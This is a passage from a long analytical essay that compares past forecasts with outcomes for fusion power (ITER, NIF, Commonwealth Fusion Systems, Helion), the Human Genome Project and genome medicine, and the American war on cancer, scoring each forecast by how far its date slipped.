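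ITER, a huge tokamak in southern France, has fallen further behind schedule. The European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States are building it together. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) gives its successive schedules. Construction began in 2010, and the machine was originally due to produce its first plasma in 2018. In 2016 ITER's council moved that date to 2025. In 2024 the project announced a new plan, with fusion between deuterium nuclei in 2035. This milestone is more demanding than first plasma, so the delay is not simply 17 years. The machine is still not fully assembled in late 2026, eight years after it was due to start.

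A Chinese news report, 观察者网's *全球最大“人造太阳”建造有了新进展* (2026), describes how workers lowered the seventh of nine sections of the reactor's core into place on 25 and 26 November, with about five centimetres to spare on either side. The last two should follow by the second quarter of 2027, and assembly is running six months ahead of a schedule set in 2024. A project can be ahead of its current schedule but many years behind its first one, so a fair assessment of its forecasts has to use the original date.

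Even if ITER succeeded completely, it would not be a power station. The machine should release 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a plasma gain of 10, but it has no equipment for generating electricity. Turbines that converted 40 per cent of its heat would supply about 220 megawatts, less than the roughly 300 megawatts that World Nuclear News reports the machine may need to run.

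These two cases weaken the claim that money was the only problem. If the 1976 dates had slipped by as much as the National Ignition Facility's did, the most expensive programme would have delivered its plant in about 2014 instead of 1990, and the programme with moderate growth would still have decades to go. One laser laboratory is weak evidence for this estimate, and ITER has the added burden of seven partners. Still, more money would probably have brought fusion sooner, but well after the planned dates.

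### Has fusion been getting closer?

Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, tested the old joke that fusion is always decades away. They found 45 publications from 1986 to 2022 that estimated how many years away fusion was, separated statements about a first plant on the grid from those about commercial plants, and fitted a trend to each group. They report that the estimated wait was 19.3 years thirty years ago, 28.3 twenty years ago, 27.8 ten years ago, and 17.8 at the time of writing. These figures match the curve they fitted to statements about a first plant, so they are smoothed values rather than averages for those years. They conclude that the joke is wrong, "technically speaking", and that progress is accelerating.

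The trouble with this conclusion is that a shrinking distance isn't enough. When a project runs to time, the distance to its goal shrinks by one year every year. Over these thirty years it should have shrunk by thirty, and it shrank by one and a half. Adding each distance to the year it refers to gives the date that people in the field were expecting:

| Year | Years away | Implied date of a first plant |
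|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 | 2011 |
| 2002 | 28.3 | 2030 |
| 2012 | 27.8 | 2040 |
| 2022 | 17.8 | 2040 |

The expected date for fusion power moved back by almost thirty years over the first two decades and did not change in the third. This is a better record than the joke that fusion is always decades away suggests. But it shows only what people expected, and some of the recent optimism came from start-ups that had investors to persuade.

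Takeda and colleagues also fitted straight lines. In their table of results, the distance to a first plant fell by about 0.25 years for each year that passed (a slope of −0.25), and the distance to commercial plants fell by about 0.43 years. (One sentence in their text swaps the two.) Neither slope is statistically significant, so the lines alone don't rule out that fusion got no closer. A slope of −1, which would mean progress on schedule, fits even less well. The paper's figures imply that it lies nearly four standard errors from the estimate for a first plant, which is enough to reject it, and nearly two from the estimate for commercial plants, which is borderline. The curves are statistically significant. On the curves, the distance to commercial plants peaked at 53 years in 2001, and the distance to a first plant peaked at 29 years in 2006.

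All of this depends on the statements being forecasts, and many are not. Of the 26 entries about commercial power, 11 do little more than repeat the joke, in versions ranging from 25 years to 50. Takeda and colleagues reasoned that an author who repeats a number probably believes it, but that seems doubtful for people who were complaining about the number or making fun of it. The study records one of the 11 as a forecast of 50 years, although it comes from a book whose author wanted "to dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away".

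Other entries are lower limits. An article from 2000 correctly put a first plant "at least 25 years away", but the study treats this as a forecast of exactly 25 years. Takeda and colleagues acknowledge that they could not make the search systematic and that bias affects many of the statements. Their data can probably show that the field became more pessimistic and then more optimistic, but not how fast fusion is approaching.

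Peter Turchi, a plasma physicist with 60 years in the field, recalls a different pattern in *Fusion power's future* (2022): the reactor was ten years away when the research programmes were ten years old, twenty years away when they were twenty years old, and so on. The 53-year peak in 2001 fits this pattern well, since the programmes were then about fifty years old. The later statements don't fit, because they put the reactor fewer years away even though the programmes were older.

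Turchi also points out that engineers used to tell the same thirty-year joke about electric rocket engines, which hundreds of spacecraft now use. Those engineers could build and test new versions quickly. Fusion machines have mostly been too big and expensive for that, which is one reason some people are more hopeful about smaller ones.

### Holdren's bet and the companies' dates

Private companies now forecast the earliest dates for fusion power. The largest is Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which spun out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2018. It has raised $4 billion, about 30 per cent of all capital invested in the fusion industry, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026). That implies a total of roughly $13 billion for the industry, so the next decade should show how much a lack of money was delaying fusion.

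The company is building a tokamak called SPARC in Massachusetts, with a much stronger magnetic field than existing machines of its size. Its designers predict a plasma gain above 10. *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round* (Trabish, 2026) quotes the chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, describing SPARC in August 2026 as "about 80% complete". A few days later, *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), a post on the company's blog, said that operation would start "in coming months". Shankland works for the company, but the post gives a checkable reason for confidence. Outside experts who reviewed the early design worried mainly about whether anyone could build the magnets, and the company has since built and tested 13 of the main magnets. The company plans for a larger machine, ARC, to deliver about 400 megawatts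 of electricity to the grid in Virginia in the early 2030s.

Helion, a Washington state company backed by Sam Altman, set earlier dates and has begun to retreat from them. In 2021 it said that its Polaris prototype could demonstrate net electricity, meaning more electricity than the machine consumes, as soon as 2024. It has not done so. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, reports that the company now speaks only of "demonstrating electricity from fusion", a goal that any amount of electricity from fusion would meet. Helion says that "net electricity" was poorly defined and caused confusion. Anyone who took the goal from the company's current website could score Polaris as a success even if it never produced net electricity.

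Helion also announced in 2023 that it would supply Microsoft with electricity by 2028 from a plant called Orion. It now promises "initial operations" that year, without defining them, and one of its executives said in the summer that the plant would not reach its full power of 50 megawatts before 2029 or 2030. Two plasma physicists questioned the design itself in papers published in 2026. Timothée Nicolas found that a machine like Polaris probably could not produce enough fusion energy to cover its losses. Karl Lackner doubted that the fuel's nuclei could stay much hotter than the electrons around them, as Helion's approach requires. The company replies that it recovers energy more efficiently than its critics assume, and does so before the fuel has time to cool. Some investors are still funding Helion. Stiffler (2026), in *Helion funding round grows to $500M*, reported another $35 million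 a week after Neuhauser's article.

Holdren, by contrast, writes in the 2026 version of the Belfer Center note that he would bet against a successful commercial fusion reactor before 2050. He gives no odds and says he has not followed the field closely since January 2017. But a committee he chaired reported in 1989 that large-scale commercial fusion would come in 2015 at the earliest and probably in 2030 or later. That forecast, which Takeda and colleagues include in their table, has held up much better than the dates Congress and the 1976 planners chose.

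Holdren and Commonwealth Fusion Systems could both be right. If ARC sends power to the grid in 2033 but loses money, Holdren will win his bet even though the company has kept its promise. A plasma gain above 1 in SPARC would be a first for a tokamak and would show that the company can build what it designs, but it would show little about how long the walls last under neutron bombardment, whether a plant can breed enough tritium, or what the electricity will cost. The company's near-term goal for SPARC therefore looks much safer than its date for ARC, which depends on all three. Given how fusion schedules have gone so far, the late 2030s seem a better guess for ARC than the early 2030s, if it works at all.

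### Scoring the claims

The table leaves out Holdren's bet because he promised nothing. Where a forecaster gave a range of dates, the ratio uses the latest one, which favours the forecaster. As with the brain simulations, some rows overlap and are not independent cases. The first four all concern usable fusion power in some form, and two give dates for ITER's first plasma.

| Who and what | Said | Due | Kind of claim | Outcome | Slip ratio |
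|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhabha: controlled fusion as an energy source | 1955 | 1975 | Capability | Not reached by late 2026 | At least 71 ÷ 20 = 3.6 |
| Rose: fusion on the power grid | 1968 | 1993–2003 | Impact | Not reached by late 2026 | At least 58 ÷ 35 = 1.7 |
| US planners: a demonstration plant, if budgets rose | 1976 | 1990–2005 | Capability | Budgets fell; no plant by late 2026 | Void, or at least 50 ÷ 29 = 1.7 |
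| US Congress: a demonstration plant | 1980 | 2000 | Capability | Not reached by late 2026 | At least 46 ÷ 20 = 2.3 |
| National Ignition Facility: ignition | 2006 | 2012 | Capability | Reached in December 2022 | 16 ÷ 6 = 2.7 |
| ITER: first plasma, original date | 2010 | 2018 | Capability | Not reached by late 2026 | At least 16 ÷ 8 = 2 |
| ITER: first plasma, revised date | 2016 | 2025 | Capability | Not reached by late 2026 | At least 10 ÷ 9 = 1.1 |
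| Helion: net electricity from Polaris | 2021 | 2024 | Capability | Not reached; company changed the goal | At least 5 ÷ 3 = 1.7 |
| Helion: electricity for Microsoft | 2023 | 2028 | Impact | Not yet due; company softened the wording | None yet |
| ITER: deuterium fusion | 2024 | 2035 | Capability | Not yet due | None yet |
| Commonwealth Fusion Systems: ARC on the power grid | 2026 | Early 2030s | Impact | Not yet due | None yet |

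## The Human Genome Project and genome medicine

The Human Genome Project finished more than two years ahead of its deadline. Between 1990 and 2003, laboratories in six countries worked out the order of nearly all of the about three billion chemical letters in the human genome, the full set of human DNA. The project's leaders also forecast what the sequence would do for medicine, often for 2010 or 2020, and those forecasts were much less accurate than its schedule.

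### The sequence

Planners originally told the US Congress that the Human Genome Project would cost about $3 billion in 1991 dollars and end by late 2005. According to the National Human Genome Research Institute's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003), it ended in April 2003 and cost $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. The institute led the American effort with the Department of Energy, whose list of yearly American budgets for 1988 to 2003 adds up to about $3.8 billion before adjusting for inflation. The saving appears only in inflation-adjusted dollars, but that is a fair comparison because the original estimate was in 1991 dollars.

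NHGRI's *Human Genome Project* puts the sequence declared complete in 2003 at 92 per cent of the genome, with fewer than 400 gaps, mostly in complex or repetitive stretches that the machines of the time could not read. The Telomere-to-Telomere consortium filled the last gaps in March 2022. If completion requires every letter, the project took 32 years instead of the planned 15, a slip ratio of 2.1. That measure seems harsh, because the standard for a finished sequence exempted unreadable regions. The standard also predated the 2003 announcement, since laboratories had already applied it to one chromosome in 1999. The 2003 sequence covered about 99 per cent of the regions that contain genes, which were the parts most researchers wanted.

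Collins, McKusick and Jegalian admit in *Implications of the Genome Project for Medical Science* that in 1990 there was "very little reason to be confident" about the 2005 date. The planners responded by setting intermediate goals. Before trying to sequence human DNA on a large scale, they paid for maps, which are sets of markers at known positions along the chromosomes. The maps showed where each fragment of sequence belonged, and they immediately helped people hunting for disease genes. One map was finished a year early with at least four times the planned detail. Laboratories also improved their machines and practised on smaller genomes, such as those of yeast and a roundworm.

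As a result, most of the human sequence came late. By March 1999, more than eight years in, laboratories had finished or nearly finished only 15 per cent of it. A forecaster who extended that average rate would have expected the project to end around 2047. But laboratories had a rough draft of 90 per cent by June 2000 and the finished version less than three years later. Competition from Celera, the geneticist Craig Venter's company, helped, and so did increased funding. The American genome budget rose every year, from $28 million in 1988 to $437 million in 2003, whereas fusion budgets fell after the 1970s.

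### The cost of reading a genome

Sequencing then became cheaper much faster than most people expected. NHGRI estimates that a second human genome would have cost about $50 million in 2003. In 2004 it began a grant programme that aimed to cut the cost to $100,000 within five years. By August 2010 laboratories were paying about $20,000, according to NHGRI's *The Road to the $1000 Genome* (2010). Most of the improvement came from machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once instead of hundreds.

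The fall in the cost of sequencing a human genome is usually compared with Moore's law, the tendency of computing power to double every two years. DataHub, using NHGRI's figures, puts the cost at over $95 million in 2001 and $525 in 2022. If it had halved every two years, it would have been about $66,000 in 2022. In October 2026 Ultima Genomics (2026), which makes sequencing machines, announced a $60 genome, although companies differ in which costs they count.

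Some forecasts were still a little too hopeful. In 2010 Francis Collins, the physician and geneticist who became the project's leader in 1993, expected the cost of sequencing a human genome to fall below $1,000 in three to five years. It was just under $1,500 in late 2015.

NHGRI's figures also leave out the cost of interpreting the results. Between 2001 and 2022 the cost of reading a genome fell about 180,000-fold, but working out what a genome means for a patient did not become easier nearly as fast. Computers likewise reached the speed Markram wanted for his simulated brain at about the time he expected. In both cases, something other than the rapidly improving technology held up the result.

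### The forecasts for medicine

Most of the dated medical forecasts came from Collins. In *Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project*, a lecture to Massachusetts doctors, Collins (1999) described an imaginary patient of 2010 called John, a 23-year-old with high cholesterol who smokes a pack of cigarettes a day. Fifteen genetic tests from a single cheek swab put his risk of heart disease at two and a half times the average, colon cancer at four times and lung cancer at six times. Drugs matched to his genes bring his heart risk down to normal, and his doctor plans a colonoscopy every year from the age of 45. Alarmed by the lung cancer result, John joins a support group and quits smoking.

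Politicians made bolder predictions but gave fewer dates. At a ceremony for the draft sequence in June 2000, President Bill Clinton said that genome science would "revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases", but he did not say when, according to the White House's *Remarks by the President, Prime Minister Tony Blair of England* (2000). Venter saw "at least the potential" to end cancer deaths within the lifetimes of those present. Clinton gave a firm date only for the finished sequence, which he promised before the fiftieth anniversary of the discovery of DNA's double helix. The laboratories finished it days before the anniversary.

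A reporter asked Collins for dates an hour later. *White House Press Briefing* (2000) records his forecast that within ten years people would be able to learn their genetic risks for common illnesses, and that in "another 15 or 20 years" there would be "a complete transformation in therapeutic medicine". He and the geneticist Victor McKusick published a fuller set of forecasts in 2001.

Several of these predictions came true. Collins and McKusick expected researchers to start finding genes for the most common illnesses within five to seven years, and by 2007 researchers were finding many such genes. The two also expected tests for many common conditions by 2010. Companies were selling such tests to the public by then, and Collins, who tried them, found his results "rather riveting" despite their limited medical value. He had also predicted that the United States would ban genetic discrimination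 by 2010. Congress passed a ban in 2008, although it covers only health insurance and employment.

Getting doctors to use the tests has taken much longer. In *Implications of the Human Genome Project for Medical Science*, Collins and McKusick (2001) wrote that genetic prediction would reach "the medical mainstream in the next decade or so". Doctors now test many women with a family history of breast cancer for harmful variants of the BRCA genes. But few healthy people have their genomes read as part of ordinary care, even though Human Longevity (2026) sells the service for $599. Routine use was still an aim 15 years after that decade ended. In November 2026 Illumina (2026), another maker of sequencing machines, announced that it would sequence genomes for a study in Singapore, under a headline about helping to bring precision medicine "into everyday healthcare".

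John's case has held up less well. In *Promises, promises, and precision medicine* (2019), Joyner and Paneth reported that nobody had found a gene that multiplies the risk of lung cancer by six. Smoking multiplies it by at least 20, so John already had a better reason to stop. They also cited an analysis of 18 studies that did not support the idea that people change their habits when they learn their genetic risks. Since 2021, an American expert panel has recommended that everyone start screening for colon cancer at 45, so John would not need a genetic test to get that advice.

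The first of Collins and McKusick's three main expectations for 2020 was that doctors would routinely check patients' genes before prescribing many drugs. By 2010 Collins could name more than a dozen drugs for which genes predicted a patient's response. But Joyner and Paneth found that trials had mostly failed to show a benefit from genetic testing for patients taking common types of drug, apart from some success in avoiding rare, serious reactions. The trials they cite found no advantage in using genes to set the dose of warfarin, which prevents blood clots. Warfarin ought to have been an ideal case because too much of it causes dangerous bleeding.

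They also expected gene-based "designer drugs" for diabetes, high blood pressure and mental illness, but the drugs genetics has helped produce are mostly for cancers and rare diseases. A third forecast was that laboratories would profile the genes of every tumour and doctors would choose treatment to match. Many patients with advanced cancer now get such a profile, but not all patients do, and only a small fraction of tumours have a fault that an existing drug can attack. One randomised trial found no advantage for treatment based on tumour sequencing over conventional treatment. Given these failures, the "complete transformation" of treatment that Collins alone had forecast in June 2000 has not happened either, at least in any strong sense.

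Other forecasts from the project are easier to check. A newsletter in the Human Genome Project Information Archive predicted that the number of drugs would rise from about 500 in 2000 to at least 3,000 by 2020. US regulators approved fewer than 1,000 new drugs in that time, so the total fell far short. According to Progress Educational Trust's *Genetic predictions*, Collins also forecast an average lifespan of 90 by 2030. Life expectancy in the United States is about 79.

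### Why treatments lagged behind the sequence

One reason is that common diseases turned out to have far more genetic causes than people had hoped. Many geneticists thought a few common DNA variants would explain most of the inherited risk of each disease. Collins and McKusick wrote that researchers expected "five to ten - and perhaps more" genes for diabetes. *Genome-wide association studies* compare the DNA of thousands of people who have a disease with that of thousands who do not, to find variants that are more common in the patients. These studies linked diabetes, heart disease and depression to many hundreds of variants each, which together explained only a small part of the differences in who fell ill.

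A simple calculation shows why this undermines John's test results. If each variant raises the risk of a disease by 10 per cent, a single variant is useless as a warning. To reach six times the normal risk, a person would have to carry about 19 more such variants than average, because 1.1 to the power of 19 is about 6. A few people might, and doctors can look for them by adding up the effects of many variants in a *polygenic risk score*. But Joyner and Paneth report that genetic scores for heart disease add little to traditional methods, and that family history, or measurements from a tape measure and a bathroom scale, often predict illness at least as well as genes do.

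Knowing the cause of a disease doesn't supply a treatment either. Biologists have understood the molecular fault behind sickle cell disease since the 1950s, but regulators didn't approve a gene-editing treatment for it until 2023. Collins and others found the cystic fibrosis gene in 1989 after searching for about ten years, and a drug combination that works for about nine patients in ten reached the American market in 2019.

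Collins (2010), in *Has the revolution arrived?*, estimated that the search for the cystic fibrosis gene had cost $50 million, and that a good graduate student could by then repeat it in a few days. But even if the search had taken no time, patients would still have waited 30 of the 40 years for the drug. The steps after the search include finding out what the gene does, designing a molecule that corrects the fault, testing it on patients, and persuading doctors and insurers to adopt it. Cheap sequencing speeds up some of this work, but researchers running a trial still have to wait to see whether patients get better or worse.

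In a 1999 lecture, Collins showed a diagram of the route from gene to medicine and warned in the caption that new gene and drug therapies would "generally require many more years of intensive research". He also noted that most primary-care practitioners had never had an hour's formal instruction in genetics. He gave no date for cures in the lecture, so his error there was narrower than critics sometimes suggest. He expected prediction and prevention to come first and quickly, but they were the parts that depended most on common diseases having simple genetics.

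### The dispute over precision medicine

*Precision medicine* tailors prevention and treatment to individual patients, mainly based on their genes. Joyner, a physician at the Mayo Clinic, and Paneth, an epidemiologist at Michigan State University, argue that its basic assumptions are wrong. They reviewed the routes to better medicine in Collins's 1999 diagram and found that each had produced at most a few narrow successes. They found no effect of the genome project on life expectancy "or any other public health measure". They think research agencies should spend less on the genome and more on problems such as obesity, opioids and pollution.

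Life expectancy is a demanding test of genome medicine. A perfect treatment for a rare disease would barely change it, and so many other things affect it that a real benefit could be hard to see. But the critics were entitled to use it, because the advocates had promised to transform the treatment of common diseases and Collins had forecast a specific figure for lifespan.

Collins began his 2010 defence with six predictions for that year, which he had found on old slides. He judged that all six had come true, "with some caveats", but their wording made them fairly easy to fulfil. Genetic tests would "be available", doctors would "begin to" practise genetic medicine, and access would "remain inequitable". He did not score John's case or the "complete transformation", which was not yet due. He admitted that the project had "not yet directly affected the health care of most individuals".

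The rest of his defence was about the speed of research and the promise of new drugs. Genome-wide studies had pointed to hundreds of possible drug targets, and several successful cancer drugs already attacked specific molecular faults. The drugs are weaker evidence for the genome project than they look, because older research on single genes deserves much of the credit. In June 2000, before anyone had a finished sequence, Clinton mentioned patients taking such drugs for leukaemia and breast cancer. The targets also mattered less than Collins hoped, at least at first. Joyner and Paneth note that even a new class of cholesterol drugs, the PCSK9 inhibitors, came from studying rare families rather than from genome-wide studies.

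Wade (2010) reported in the New York Times article *A Decade Later, Genetic Map Yields Few New Cures* that geneticists were "almost back to square one" in the search for the roots of common disease. Collins, writing the same spring, called the number of variants they had found "astounding". Both descriptions fit, because the studies had found many variants that explained very little of common disease. Collins thought better technology would probably uncover much of the missing explanation.

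Since 2019 the best evidence for the defence has come from rare diseases. Joyner and Paneth wrote that the new cystic fibrosis drugs had "modest effects but huge costs", and a much better combination arrived within the year. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia gave a baby the first gene-editing treatment made for a single patient. He had a rare inherited disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood, and researchers took about six months to design and make a treatment for his mutation. When one gene is at fault and a drug can reach the right organ, treatment can now follow sequencing very quickly. Cost is still a serious objection to drugs made for one patient, and this method offers little for diabetes or depression, where there is no single fault to correct.

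For common diseases, the expected date of genome medicine has kept moving. Collins set John's visit in 2010. That year, he told HealthDay that "most of the revolution lies ahead in the next 10 to 20 years", and in 2021 *Precision Medicine in 2030* (Denny and Collins, 2021) presented a new set of hopes. The definition of precision medicine has also changed. The paper includes environment and lifestyle along with genes, so better health in 2030 could count as a success for precision medicine even if genomics contributed little to it.

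### Scoring the claims

The table omits the ban on genetic discrimination, which was a forecast about Congress, not science. It also omits Clinton's and Venter's hopes, which had no dates. Most of the rows for 2010 and 2020 come from Collins and his co-authors and overlap, as many of the brain and fusion rows did. Forecasts that gave a range of dates are again counted by the latest year in the range.

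| Who and what | Said | Due | Kind of claim | Outcome | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US planners: the human genome sequence | 1990 | 2005 | Deliverable | Declared complete in 2003; last gaps filled in 2022 | 13 ÷ 15 = 0.9 |
| Collins: a patient's genes guide prevention in ordinary care | 1999 | 2010 | Impact | Not routine by late 2026 | At least 27 ÷ 11 = 2.5 |
| Collins: tests for genetic risk of common illnesses | 2000 | 2010 | Deliverable | On sale by 2010, with limited medical value | At most 10 ÷ 10 = 1 |
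| Collins: a "complete transformation" of treatment | 2000 | 2015–2020 | Impact | Not reached by late 2026 | At least 26 ÷ 20 = 1.3 |
| Project newsletter: six times as many drugs | 2000 | 2020 | Impact | Not reached by late 2026 | At least 26 ÷ 20 = 1.3 |
| Collins: average lifespan of 90 | About 2000 | 2030 | Impact | Not yet due; very unlikely | None yet |
| Collins and McKusick: first genes for the most common illnesses | 2001 | 2006–2008 | Deliverable | Found in quantity by 2007 | At most 6 ÷ 7 = 0.9 |
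| Collins and McKusick: genetic prediction in mainstream medicine | 2001 | About 2011 | Impact | Only for some conditions by late 2026 | At least 25 ÷ 10 = 2.5 |
| Collins and McKusick: gene tests standard before prescribing many drugs | 2001 | 2020 | Impact | Only for some drugs by late 2026 | At least 25 ÷ 19 = 1.3 |
| Collins and McKusick: designer drugs for diabetes, high blood pressure and mental illness | 2001 | 2020 | Impact | Not reached for all three by late 2026 | At least 25 ÷ 19 = 1.3 |
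| Collins and McKusick: a genetic profile and matched treatment for every tumour | 2001 | 2020 | Impact | Not reached by late 2026 | At least 25 ÷ 19 = 1.3 |
| NHGRI: a genome for $100,000 | 2004 | 2009 | Capability | Reached by 2010 | At most 6 ÷ 5 = 1.2 |
| Collins: a genome for under $1,000 | 2010 | 2013–2015 | Capability | Just under $1,500 in late 2015; $525 in 2022 | Between 1 and 12 ÷ 5 = 2.4 |

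## The war on cancer

Since 1970, American politicians, officials and charities have set at least five deadlines for defeating cancer. Four have passed, and the country missed them all. But the age-adjusted cancer death rate has fallen by about a third since 1991, so forecasters have to decide how to score partial success.

### A cure for the bicentennial

The first date for conquering cancer came from a lobbying campaign. Mary Lasker, a philanthropist who had spent years persuading Congress to fund medical research, wanted a national effort against cancer modelled on the space programme. In December 1969 a committee she had helped to form placed a full-page advertisement in the New York Times headlined "Mr. Nixon: You can cure cancer" (Rettig, *Cancer Crusade*, 1977). It quoted Sidney Farber, a past president of the American Cancer Society: "We are so close to a cure for cancer." Farber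 thought the effort lacked only the will, money and planning that had gone into the Moon landing. The advertisement suggested conquering cancer by America's 200th birthday, in 1976.

The following summer, both houses of Congress adopted the date in a resolution that called the conquest of cancer "a national crusade to be accomplished by 1976". Rettig notes that no legislator, health official or scientist publicly called this preposterous. Everyone who wanted more money for cancer research could benefit from the resolution without being held accountable for it.

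President Nixon was more careful. In his *Statement About Proposed Legislation To Establish a National Cancer Program* (1971), he compared the task to splitting the atom and travelling to the Moon, but gave no date and warned of "a waiting period of unknown and possibly anguishing duration". That December he signed the National Cancer Act, which expanded the National Cancer Institute, the main federal funder of cancer research.

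Some of the campaigners also knew that a cure was far away. One of their memos, *Need for a Commission on the Conquest of Cancer*, conceded that drugs could successfully treat only "4 or 5 minor forms" and that cancer "is really a group of diseases". Benno Schmidt, the investor who chaired the Senate's advisory panel on cancer, later recalled that researchers did not yet understand the disease. According to Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Mission Possible?*, he and his colleagues expected effective treatments to require long investment in basic biology. So the 1976 date was mainly a goal, not a forecast. But Farber had told the public that a cure was close, and most readers of the advertisement could not have known that other experts were less confident.

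Cancer researchers can't blame a lack of money as easily as fusion researchers can. The federal government spent about $200 million on cancer research in 1970. By 2003 the National Cancer Institute's budget had reached $4 billion, roughly four times as much after inflation, although most of the increase came too late to help meet the goal of a cure by 1976.

### Measuring progress

Congress never said what would count as conquering cancer. Later goals included numbers, but whether they were met depends heavily on which figure is used.

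*Incidence* is the rate at which doctors diagnose new cases, so it rises when doctors look harder for cancer as well as when more people get it. In *Cancer Undefeated*, Bailar and Gornik (1997) report that the incidence of prostate cancer in the United States doubled between 1974 and 1990, as a new blood test came into use, with no visible effect on deaths.

*Five-year survival* is the share of patients still alive five years after their diagnosis. Published figures usually give *relative survival*, which compares patients with similar people in the general population to allow for deaths from other causes. Five-year survival can be misleading as a measure of progress because it depends on when doctors find the cancer.

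Suppose that 100 people have a cancer that causes symptoms at 67 and kills them at 70. If doctors diagnose it from the symptoms, every patient dies three years later, and five-year survival is zero. Now suppose that a screening test finds the same cancers at 63, but treatment does nothing. The patients still die at 70, which is now seven years after diagnosis, so five-year survival is 100 per cent even though nobody has lived longer. This effect is called *lead-time bias*.

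Screening can also find tumours that would never have harmed anyone. If 40 of 100 patients survive for five years, and a new test finds another 100 people with harmless tumours, five-year survival rises from 40 to 70 per cent while the same 60 people die. *Progress Against Cancer?* (Bailar and Smith, 1986) described lung cancer screening trials in which doctors found more cancers in the screened group, found them earlier and reported much better survival, but the number of deaths hardly changed.

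*Age-adjusted mortality* avoids both problems, because a death at 70 counts the same whenever the cancer was diagnosed. Statisticians average the death rates of all age groups, weighting each group by its share of a population with a fixed mix of ages. This removes the effect of a growing and ageing population. Between 1962 and 1982 the yearly number of American cancer deaths rose by 56 per cent, but the age-adjusted rate rose by only 8.7 per cent. The main drawback of mortality is that it responds slowly, since people who die this year may have been treated several years ago.

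### Halving the death rate by 2000

In 1985 the National Cancer Institute set a goal anyone could check, to halve the cancer death rate by 2000, but the baseline was less clear. The target in the institute's plan, excerpted in The Cancer Letter's *NCAB Approves Year 2000 Report*, was half the rate the institute then projected for 2000. Vincent DeVita, the institute's director, meant half the 1980 rate, which was a harder target if deaths kept rising.

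DeVita, in *The Next Fifteen Years*, explained where the reduction would come from:

- 15 per cent from halving the share of people who smoked by 1990;
- 3 per cent from fuller screening for breast and cervical cancer;
- 10 to 15 per cent from giving every patient the best existing treatment;
- 10 per cent from new treatments that were already in sight.

These add up to between 38 and 43 per cent. Americans would also have to eat less fat and more fibre. DeVita gave no figure for the effect of this change, but it would have had to supply most of the rest. This plan was much better than the one for 1976, because other people could check each part. It also needed nearly every part to succeed, and Kahneman and Tversky expected planners to be too hopeful in that situation. The largest item, a cut in smoking, failed early, as about a quarter of adults still smoked in 1990, down from about a third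 in 1983.

John Bailar and Elaine Smith attacked the goal in the New England Journal of Medicine in May 1986. They pointed to the rise in age-adjusted mortality and concluded that "we are losing the war against cancer". Some colleagues had told them to leave out lung cancer, which smoking had made much more common. Excluding it turned an 8 per cent rise since 1950 into a 13 per cent fall. But deaths from stomach and cervical cancer had also changed for reasons largely unrelated to treatment, and when Bailar and Smith excluded those too, the rate had changed by less than 1 per cent in thirty years. They called the long effort to improve treatment "a qualified failure" and wanted more research on prevention.

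Many doctors wrote to the journal to disagree. DeVita and David Korn of Stanford University argued that the figures were out of date, because many people who died in 1982 had been diagnosed between 1972 and 1975, when National Cancer Act money had only just begun to flow. Two epidemiologists at the University of Texas, Deborah del Junco and John Annegers, objected to combining all ages. Between 1950 and 1980 the death rate had fallen in every age group under 50, including by 31 per cent among people in their early thirties. It had risen among older people, who account for most cancer deaths, so the overall rate did not show the improvement.

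The objection about timing was reasonable, but it also implied that deaths would soon fall. DeVita himself wrote that progress from recent treatments was already "money in the bank" and would show up in the mortality figures early in the 1990s. The death rate did peak in 1991, but Bailar and Gornik found that it had fallen only 1 per cent by 1994 and was still 6 per cent higher than in 1970. They thought that less smoking and earlier detection explained most of the improvement, and expected the rate to keep falling because so many people had already quit smoking.

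They were right about that too, although Bailar's advice on spending was less well supported. He suggested giving two-thirds of the institute's budget to prevention, but when The Cancer Letter asked how he had arrived at the figure, he called it a "rubber number".

The institute missed its goal for 2000 by a wide margin. The death rate in 1994 was 2.7 per cent higher than in 1982, and according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Treating Cancer as a Public Health Problem*, it fell by less than 1 per cent a year during the 1990s. By 2000 it was therefore only about 3 per cent below its 1982 level. The institute had stopped mentioning the goal well before 2000.

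The government did meet a more modest target. Healthy People 2000, a set of national health objectives published in 1990, called for no more than 130 cancer deaths per 100,000 people by 2000, calculated with an older method of age adjustment. This required only a small improvement, which the country achieved by 1995.

### Why fewer people die of cancer

The age-adjusted cancer death rate fell by 34 per cent between 1991 and 2023, according to the American Cancer Society's *2026 cancer facts and figures* (2026). *Cancer statistics, 2026* (Siegel, Kratzer and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 4.8 million more people would have died if death rates had stayed at their peak.

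Measuring from the peak makes the decline look larger, because smoking had helped to push the rate up beforehand. Jemal, Ward and Thun (2010), in *Declining Death Rates Reflect Progress against Cancer*, found that the rate for men in 2006 was 21 per cent below its peak but only 11 per cent below its 1970 level. In Bailar and Gornik's figures, the 1991 rate was about 7 per cent above the 1970 rate. The decline since 1970, the year before the National Cancer Act, is therefore roughly 29 per cent, which is still a large improvement.

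Reduced smoking explains the largest part of the fall in cancer death rates. Researchers at the National Cancer Institute estimated in 2024 that prevention and screening accounted for about 80 per cent of the deaths averted from lung, breast, bowel, prostate and cervical cancer between 1975 and 2020, and better treatment for about 20 per cent. Reduced smoking alone accounted for more than half of the deaths averted. The estimate leaves out leukaemia and several other cancers for which treatment has improved a great deal, so it probably understates treatment's overall contribution.

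The benefits of treatment are easiest to see where screening plays little part. Death rates for the main childhood cancers fell by about half between the 1970s and the 1990s, and even Bailar and Gornik attributed the whole decline to treatment. More recently, Siegel and colleagues report that five-year survival for myeloma, a blood cancer, rose from 32 per cent in the mid-1990s to 62 per cent. For melanoma that had spread to distant parts of the body, it rose from 16 to 35 per cent. Lead-time bias probably explains little of the melanoma increase, although better scans may have added some milder cases to the group. New drugs, including some that target faults found by sequencing tumours, are a more likely cause.

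The campaigners of 1970 promised that laboratory research would produce a cure, but much of the later decline in cancer death rates came from people giving up cigarettes. A forecaster who looked only at the prospects for new drugs would have missed the most important cause of that decline.

### Two goals for 2015

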